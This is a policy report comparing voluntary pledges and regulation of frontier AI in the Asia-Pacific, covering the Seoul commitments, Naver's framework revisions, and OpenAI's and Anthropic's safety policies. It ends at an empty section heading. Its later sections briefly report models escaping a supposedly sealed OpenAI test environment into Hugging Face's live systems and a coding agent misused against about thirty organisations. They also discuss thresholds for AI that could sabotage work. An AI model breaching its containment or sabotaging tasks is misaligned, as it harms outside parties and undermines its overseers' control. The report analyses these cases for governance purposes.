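# Industry Self-Governance and Government Regulation of Frontier AI Risk in the Asia-Pacific

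## What self-governance and regulation of frontier AI mean in the Asia-Pacific

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, which can write software, analyse documents and work through long tasks. Only a few companies can afford to build them. Governments worry about these same abilities because a model that finds flaws in computer code helps attackers as well as defenders, and one with extensive knowledge of biology may help someone make a biological weapon.

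Frontier AI developers wrote most of the safety rules they follow. Under self-governance, developers write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or through an industry body. Regulation moves some or all of that work to a public authority. Asia-Pacific governments want different mixes of the two, depending a good deal on whether their countries build frontier models or only use them.

### Drawing the line around the frontier

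Because the most advanced AI models keep changing, each law or pledge sets its own definition of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the pledges companies signed in Seoul, defines it as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory). This definition stays current as the technology advances, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it covers a given model.

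A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, is firmer. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compares the thresholds now in law. The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and it also considers whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls below South Korea's threshold. Singapore's framework for generative AI defines its scope by the kind of content a system produces instead of by compute, so it covers even small generative tools.

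A model's size is only an indirect measure of its ability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### From company policy to binding rule

A company's own policy is the lightest instrument. In its developed form it is a frontier safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Some company policies are much slighter. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, its release notes warned that the model might make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous, and advised users to set explicit limits, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?*

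A voluntary commitment goes a step further, with the company making a public pledge that no law obliges it to keep. The Seoul pledges are the region's best-known example. Government guidance comes next. Singapore's generative AI framework recommends that developers report incidents above a severity threshold, but doesn't set the threshold. The next step is law without fines, such as Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025. It sets national objectives and creates a headquarters under the prime minister but, as Haggard and McKinney (2026) explain in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, imposes no obligations on developers. The final step is binding rules with penalties, which are duties set by law or regulation that a public authority can enforce. South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, is an example.

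This ordering is based on legal form, which is an imperfect guide to what companies do. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that firms there treat a ministry's guidance as an order, because the ministry conveys its wishes through bidding and procurement.

### Who builds and who uses

China is the region's largest developer of notable AI models. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Alibaba released 11, more than any company except OpenAI and Google, while DeepSeek and South Korea's LG AI Research released four each. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since the curators also include models for historical significance or heavy citation.

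Tests make it easier to judge how close the Chinese developers are to the frontier. In July 2026 the British and American AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced AI and advise government, usually without power to punish) ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with those models' raw capability rather than what customers could use. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and Moonshot cannot recall it.

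South Korea is harder to classify. Haggard and McKinney describe its national projects as frontier-scale systems trained and controlled domestically. But Schwab and colleagues list it among the jurisdictions with no frontier developer because, according to published estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by 30 July 2026. These descriptions can both be true, since South Korea is spending heavily to catch up.

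Australia, Singapore, Japan and India are on the same list, and they mostly use models from elsewhere. Most of Southeast Asia does too. In *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, Nachiappan (2026) observes that governments there want AI for productivity, public services and investment, and are generally not trying to lead at the frontier. Malaysia, for instance, welcomes data centres from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and stays open to Huawei.

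### Home countries, host countries and their leverage

A developer's home country is where it is based. A host country is any other country where people train or use its models. South Korea is home to LG AI Research and host to OpenAI. Australia is a host country but has no frontier developers of its own.

A developer's home government can regulate the people who train a model before they release it, and its orders can affect every market at once. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, and that the company responded by disabling both models for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and neither the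 Australian nor the Japanese government could have ordered Anthropic to restore it. The department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

A host government has less leverage over a foreign developer than the home government does. It cannot license or tax the developer in the same way, and it usually sees the model only as a finished product. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of what strict host rules can achieve. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so a strict host gets better documents but not a safer model. On the other, safety measures for frontier models are part of the model itself, and making a separate version for each market costs so much that developers follow the strictest rule everywhere. The second argument is plausible for a market the size of the EU but much weaker for Singapore,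 which a developer could leave at little cost.

Control of market access is still the most direct leverage a host country has over foreign developers. South Korea uses it by requiring major foreign developers to appoint a domestic agent whom Korean officials can reach. The strength of this leverage depends on whether the developer needs the country's customers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* counts market power as leverage where it makes a country an "indispensable consumer" of AI services. The leverage also depends on whether the government can withhold access. It cannot do so with an open-weight model, since users can copy the file and then strip out its safety training.

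Data centres give governments another lever. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House argues for national AI strategies in countries outside the two leading powers and advises them to bargain with their location, markets and energy to secure infrastructure. A government that grants land and electricity could attach safety conditions, but it might hesitate because it wants the investment. It also may not have full authority over the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) raises the possibility that American jurisdiction follows American operators abroad.

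A government can set requirements for AI suppliers without a new law by writing them into its own contracts. One of Japan's two incident-reporting provisions applies to government suppliers through such terms. Brookings sees public purchasing mainly as a way for countries such as Japan and South Korea to support their own suppliers, which could eventually turn a host country for foreign developers' models into a home country for developers. However, contract terms protect the government as a buyer, not the model's other users.

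### The case for self-governance

Developers know their systems best because they hold the training records and see how people misuse their models, while officials often start from a public summary. Developers can also change a model quickly. The gap in knowledge is widening. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest models.

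Rules also go out of date quickly. Governments wrote much of the existing guidance for models several steps behind those now in use. The EU had to defer its duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because, as Haggard and McKinney recount, the standards and tools for compliance were not ready. This is a stronger argument against rules that fix a technical method than against rules in general. A legislature can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and leave the choice of test to people who keep it up to date.

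Regulation may also deter investment. A small market that imposes costly duties may get the newest models late, or lose a data centre to a neighbour. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, goes further, arguing that attempts by such countries to constrain frontier development were always marginal and are now counterproductive. He thinks these countries should govern how people deploy AI instead.

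In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and the Pacific trade forum APEC. They argue that voluntary standards can achieve what the EU seeks through legal compliance. The documents show that governments share goals, but they cannot show whether companies changed their conduct. Schwab and colleagues offer a more specific reason to take soft rules seriously. A bank follows its supervisor's guidance because the supervisor already has power over it. Few Asia-Pacific regulators have that kind of power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

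### The case against, with a worked example

A developer that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that does not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model, and each can either complete its safety tests or cut them short and ship early. If both complete them, each earns 6. If only one cuts them short, it takes customers from the other and earns 8, while the other earns 2. If both cut them short, neither gains a lead, both lose some trust because of accidents, and each earns 4.

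| A's choice | B's choice | No penalty (A, B) | Penalty of 3 on either (A, B) | Penalty of 3 on A only (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes tests | Completes tests | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Cuts tests | Completes tests | 8, 2 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Completes tests | Cuts tests | 2, 8 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Cuts tests | Cuts tests | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |

With no penalty, A does better by cutting its tests whatever B does. A earns 8 instead of 6 if B completes its tests, and 4 instead of 2 if B cuts them. B reasons the same way, so both cut and earn 4, although both would prefer to earn 6 each by completing their tests. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither A nor B is reckless or dishonest.

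With a penalty of 3 for cutting, testing becomes the better choice. If B tests, A now earns 6 by testing and 5 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 2 by testing and 1 by cutting. Any penalty above 2 has this effect if it is certain. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, a penalty of 3 has an expected value of 0.75, which is too small to change the choice, and the penalty would have to exceed 8. It must also apply to both developers. In the last column it applies only to A, so A tests and earns 2 while B cuts and earns 8. A host country has a similar problem if its rules reach American companies but not the publisher of a downloadable Chinese model.

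Developers face this choice repeatedly, and each can threaten to cut in future if the other cuts now. Cutting then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so a developer that values each round at least half as much as the one before has no reason to cut. Self-governance can therefore last without a regulator, but only if each developer can see what the other did.

Outsiders often cannot see how self-governance works in practice. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not given Britain's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access has since improved, and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research now test some models before release by agreement with the developers. But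 evaluators told researchers that access is inconsistent and that they get days when they would want weeks. Government involvement does not solve this by itself. Schwab and colleagues found that in most of the jurisdictions with evaluation provisions, the party being evaluated usually conducts the evaluation.

The table leaves out harm to third parties because A and B do not bear it. Two developers could therefore agree on a level of risk that suits them both but leaves everyone else worse off. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, against roughly thirty organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in what it believed was a sealed test environment had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Some press coverage treated this as loss of control, where people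 can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Woodward and Rogoyski object that OpenAI's staff had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. On either account, Hugging Face bore the consequences of a test it had no part in designing.

### Four questions

Four questions put a company's pledge in Beijing and a statute in Seoul on the same footing.

Self-governance refers to what a developer promises, and regulation refers to what the law requires. A description of either must include which models it covers and whether the duty falls on the company that trained the model or on the business that uses it.

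Independent evaluation means that someone the developer does not control tests a model or the developer's safeguards. A safety institute may be able to run these tests but have no way to act on a bad result. Schwab and colleagues found no such institute with enforcement powers.

Someone must discover a failure before anyone can respond to it. Incident reporting means telling an authority that an AI system has caused harm or acted outside its authorisation. It works only if the rule states whom companies must tell, what they must report, by when, and what happens if they don't. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the same study, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Punishment can also discourage companies from reporting candidly, which is the argument for limited-use protection, a rule restricting how authorities may use what a company reports in enforcement against that company.

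Evidence of how laws and company commitments work in practice has to come from what developers released, delayed or disclosed, and from what officials did when something went wrong. The text alone is not enough, because a strict law may go unenforced and a company may scrupulously keep a loose promise.

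## Voluntary pledges at the Seoul and New Delhi summits

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since. The signatories promised to decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and to publish a frontier safety framework within about nine months. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made a second set of voluntary pledges on different subjects.

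### What the Seoul text asks of a company

The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the commitments has eight numbered clauses, and the first four form a sequence. A company assesses the risks of its frontier models before releasing them (clause I). It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated (II). It explains how it will keep risk below those thresholds, including how it will secure the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models (III). It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV), and promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot bring the risk down.

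Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It tests a new model and finds that the model can do this. It adds safeguards, such as filters on biological questions, and tests again. Under its promise, it may release the model only if the safeguards hold. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards, so it could set the threshold high enough to keep the promise without ever changing a release.

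The remaining clauses deal with accountability. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V), assign responsibility for safety internally (VI), report publicly on what they have done (VII) and explain what part outsiders play (VIII). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

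Much of the wording leaves companies discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, for instance on whether a company assesses risk during training and consults its home government about thresholds. Under Clause VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. There is no penalty for breaking a promise, and no organisation is responsible for checking compliance.

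The text also favours home countries over host countries. When information is too sensitive to publish, companies should share it with trusted actors, but the only governments the clause mentions are the companies' home governments. Australia's government would count as a trusted actor for OpenAI only if OpenAI chose to treat it as one.

Companies may change their approach as the science develops. If they do, they promise to tell the public and give their reasons.

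### Who published a framework

Five of the twenty signatories are based in the Asia-Pacific. Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added Chinese companies, including MiniMax, when it updated the list three days before the Paris summit.

| Company | Home country | Framework | Revised since |
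|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | South Korea | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | February 2025, for AI on its devices only | No revision announced on its June 2026 ethics page |
| Zhipu AI | China | None | – |
| MiniMax | China | None | – |
| 01.AI | China | None | – |

The entries for the three Chinese companies follow the December 2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That version lists twelve published frameworks, and in *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still counted twelve developers with a published framework in September 2026.

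Researchers disagree about how many signatories broke the promise to publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count six, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The higher count includes Samsung and IBM, which summarised its existing practices. By that count, twelve of the twenty signatories kept the promise, including only one of the five from the Asia-Pacific.

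Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers models that run on phones and household electronics. The company tests them for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks them to find security flaws. If it finds any, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one before a second assessment. Samsung sets no threshold for severe risk and does not promise to withhold a model, so the framework omits the main requirements of clauses II and IV.

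Samsung had undertaken to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", even if it could fairly argue that the Seoul clauses on testing apply only to frontier models and not to refrigerator software. On its *AI Ethics* page, Samsung presents the document as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge and doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The low Chinese numbers have more than one possible explanation. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set of domestic commitments instead. Stelling and colleagues record that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul text by late 2025, so two of the region's most prolific developers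 could not have broken its commitments.

### Naver's first framework

Naver runs search, shopping and other online services in South Korea and trains its own language models, HyperCLOVA X. It published its framework about eight months before the deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described the framework as the first attempt of its kind in the country.

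In that framework, Naver (2024) addressed the risks of loss of control, which it defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as using a model to develop a biochemical weapon.

To address the risk of losing control of AI, Naver aimed to evaluate its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Performance has no single unit, so Naver suggested the amount of computation as an indicator. For example, if Naver evaluated a model in January that was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and in February finished one trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would evaluate the new model immediately instead of waiting until April. Naver did not say what result would count as dangerous or how it would respond.

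Its release rule for misuse depended on whether a system had a general or special purpose and how much it needed safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

Naver gave biochemical weaponisation as its example of a special use. A general chatbot that could help with such a weapon would therefore fall in the top right cell, and Naver would release it only after blocking the dangerous capability.

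The company's Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss possible risks. A risk management working group chose which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the decision.

### The 2026 rewrite

Naver replaced this framework on 7 July 2026 with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which covers services instead of models. Song Dae-seop, the company's policy lead, said Naver made the change because the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to designing services that combine several models for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

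Under the new system, Naver assigns each service a risk class based on whom it might harm (users, other members of society, or the businesses and others around the service) and how (physically, economically or through unjust discrimination). A service in a field that South Korea's Framework Act on AI defines as high-impact is assessed before launch if it could seriously affect people. A narrow, low-impact service needs only basic precautions, and Naver deals with remaining problems after launch.

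The effect on the Seoul pledge is easiest to see clause by clause.

| Seoul clause | Naver in 2024 | Naver in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risk | Every three months or at a sixfold gain | Impact assessment before launch for the riskiest services, with safety evaluations of services before and after launch |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | A release matrix for misuse, no threshold for loss of control | Classes of service risk, with no level that Naver calls intolerable |
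| III. Explain mitigations and secure unreleased weights | Guardrails and restricted access, nothing on weights | Measures suited to each service, nothing on weights |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | No release in the worst case, nothing on halting development | No rule for withholding a service |
| V. Keep improving methods | Korean-language safety datasets and university research | A dedicated AI Safety Center and university research |
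| VI. Assign responsibility | The board decides | The board decides, with two layers of staff below it |
| VII. Report publicly | The framework and parts of its research | Regular progress reports |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Universities, users and a public red-teaming contest | Independent experts advise on evaluations and major decisions |

Naver has improved on its first framework for the items in the lower half of the table. Its AI Safety Center, set up in March 2026, works full time on what committees used to share. Naver is weaker on the items in the upper half, where it dropped the loss-of-control category, the quarterly timetable and the instruction not to release. It still evaluates each service against its safety standards, but it doesn't say what happens if a service fails.

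The change makes commercial sense. Many of Naver's services now combine its own models with other companies', and the risk that a shopping agent will cheat customers is more likely than the risk that it will disempower humanity. But the Seoul pledge covers severe risks from frontier models, and Naver now promises less on those risks than it did in 2024.

### Measuring whether companies kept their word

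Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the pledge to satisfy. To assess how much the frameworks commit companies to, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores.

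The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Naver's 2024 framework scored 10%, the second lowest. It earned 18% for governance, but only 7% each for identifying and analysing risks and 8% for treating them.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Aviation had decades to develop its practices, and some criteria, such as having a dedicated risk executive, go well beyond what the Seoul text requires, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge. But an impossible standard doesn't fully explain low scores either, because a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%.

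A company can also write a good framework and ignore it, or have better practices than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviewers to catch such lapses. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

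Zhu examined whether companies kept their promise to explain changes to their frameworks. He collected 43 published versions and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, he checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. Companies left 64% of these changes undisclosed if vague mentions don't count as disclosure, and 30% if they do.

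Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict test, companies kept silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's coding needs some caution because a language model did the first pass and no second person coded the changes independently. Still, the lenient figure alone would mean that companies regularly fall short of what they promised in Seoul.

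Naver's rewrite fits the pattern. The company explains at some length why it moved to services and notes that it built on the misuse risks in its earlier framework, but it doesn't mention that it dropped the loss-of-control evaluations.

Some critics attribute these results to the pledges' design. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses several governance regimes on six dimensions and finds that voluntary commitments by frontier developers fail on four and show strain on the other two. The developers choose the risks and the criteria, revise the commitments alone, and do not have to justify their decisions to any outside body.

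### Do pledges turn into law?

Defenders of the Seoul commitments can accept most of this and still argue that pledges are a starting point. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued at a July 2025 panel that some harms could spread too quickly for anyone to respond afterwards, so companies need a new kind of tool to spot them in advance. He described the frameworks as in an experimental phase, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). On this view, companies work out what is feasible, others copy them, and legislators eventually write the common practice into law.

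The sequence of events supports him. The first companies published such policies in September 2023, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts, and the Seoul signatories adopted the same approach in 2024. Two jurisdictions have since given legal weight to these policies, which began as voluntary commitments. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

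California's fine for developers that break their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, because a vague framework carries the least legal risk. Legislators can avoid this by specifying what a framework must contain, and the EU code goes some way toward this by setting its own risk management criteria.

Neither example comes from the Asia-Pacific, where the best evidence is from China. Singer points out that an industry alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But a government ministry guides that alliance. The alliance may have made the pledge because officials were already planning to regulate, in which case the pledge didn't cause the rules.

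In South Korea, legislation has partly shaped voluntary safety frameworks. Naver cites the Framework Act as one reason for rewriting its framework and adopts the Act's high-impact category. A company that organises its safety work around the Act will naturally concentrate on what the Act covers.

### New Delhi and severe risk

The summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, according to TIME, but by the fourth, in New Delhi, the emphasis had moved to investment and access. Governments would probably have built on the Seoul pledge at later summits if it had become a norm among them as well as among companies. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration at the New Delhi summit.

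Leading global developers and a group of Indian ones made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that the minister named Sarvam and Soket among the Indian companies when announcing the commitments.

Under the first of two commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* lists as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. Governments could use these findings to track AI's effects on jobs and productivity. Under the second, companies will test their systems more thoroughly in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly, especially in the Global South.

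Both commitments have value for a host country. India's government cannot see how its citizens use ChatGPT unless OpenAI tells it, and a model that works well in English may do badly in Tamil. The second commitment's stated purpose is reliability and access, but it could also help with severe risk if companies also checked whether their safeguards hold in languages such as Tamil.

Neither New Delhi commitment mentions thresholds, dangerous capabilities or withholding a model. The Seoul promises still stand for the companies that made them, since nothing in New Delhi cancelled them. But an Indian developer that signed only the New Delhi commitments in February 2026 has promised nothing about severe risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors more urgently than ever,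 but complained that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the existence of any commitments as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

### Why India decided against an AI law

India had chosen a light approach to AI regulation at home before it hosted the summit. The India AI Governance Guidelines, published by its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025, advise against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the harms AI can cause, and that the government can amend those laws where it finds gaps. The guidelines also favour innovation over restraint when other considerations are equal.

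They recommend new institutions and voluntary measures instead of a statute. A group drawn from several ministries would coordinate policy with advice from an expert committee, an AI Safety Institute would handle testing and research, and a national database would collect reports of AI incidents.

India has since made binding rules on one narrow subject, deepfakes. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content and faster removal of unlawful material. The general laws the guidelines rely on mostly apply after someone has been harmed. Neither those laws nor the platform rules require a developer to test a frontier model for severe risk before offering it to Indian users.

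## How OpenAI and Anthropic weigh safety against speed

OpenAI and Anthropic supply much of the frontier AI used in the Asia-Pacific. In countries without binding rules for frontier models, people depend on safety rules that these two American companies wrote for themselves, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies came under strain in 2026, when each company's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

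### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training create a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended computers when given only a general goal.

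Under its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do harm before release. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework doesn't define, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI staff run automated tests on each covered model before release and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can ask for deeper testing. It then makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Outsiders test a model when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

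### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could sabotage it. The fourth covers AI that can automate research, including AI research.

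For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a novel weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the model's weights against well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the threat. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

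Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

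Outsiders have a smaller formal role. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model past the research automation threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions.

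### Measuring self-improvement

Both companies worry that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer keep up with the risks, but they use different thresholds. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is whether a model produces one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's comparable test is whether the rate of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

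Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles a year's gain. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic narrowed this test in July. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools did much of the research but the pace of progress stayed level because other sources of improvement were shrinking, even if progress would have collapsed without the tools. It reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. A separate test would still apply to a model able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

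These measurements depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

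This is the same problem the two developers face when deciding whether to cut their tests short, except that Anthropic thinks the public also loses when a careful company falls behind, because that company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument may be right, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make it.

In place of the general pledge, Anthropic made narrower commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

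| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the research automation threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| It has such a model, and all rivals that have or will soon have one can show strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
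| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the pressure to cut corners would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, but doesn't promise to. The two commitments to delay also apply only to models past the automation threshold, so a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not trigger either.

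The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions. The company offers public goals instead, and says missing them would reflect poorly on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments.

OpenAI wrote its own competition clause in 2025, which lets it lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must say publicly that it has done so, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is tighter than Anthropic's approach because OpenAI must first confirm that such a rival model exists, though OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

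Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Sometimes a revision follows a lapse. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing. That explanation is reasonable, and a regulator might have accepted it, but Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval to make the change.

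### The break-in at Hugging Face

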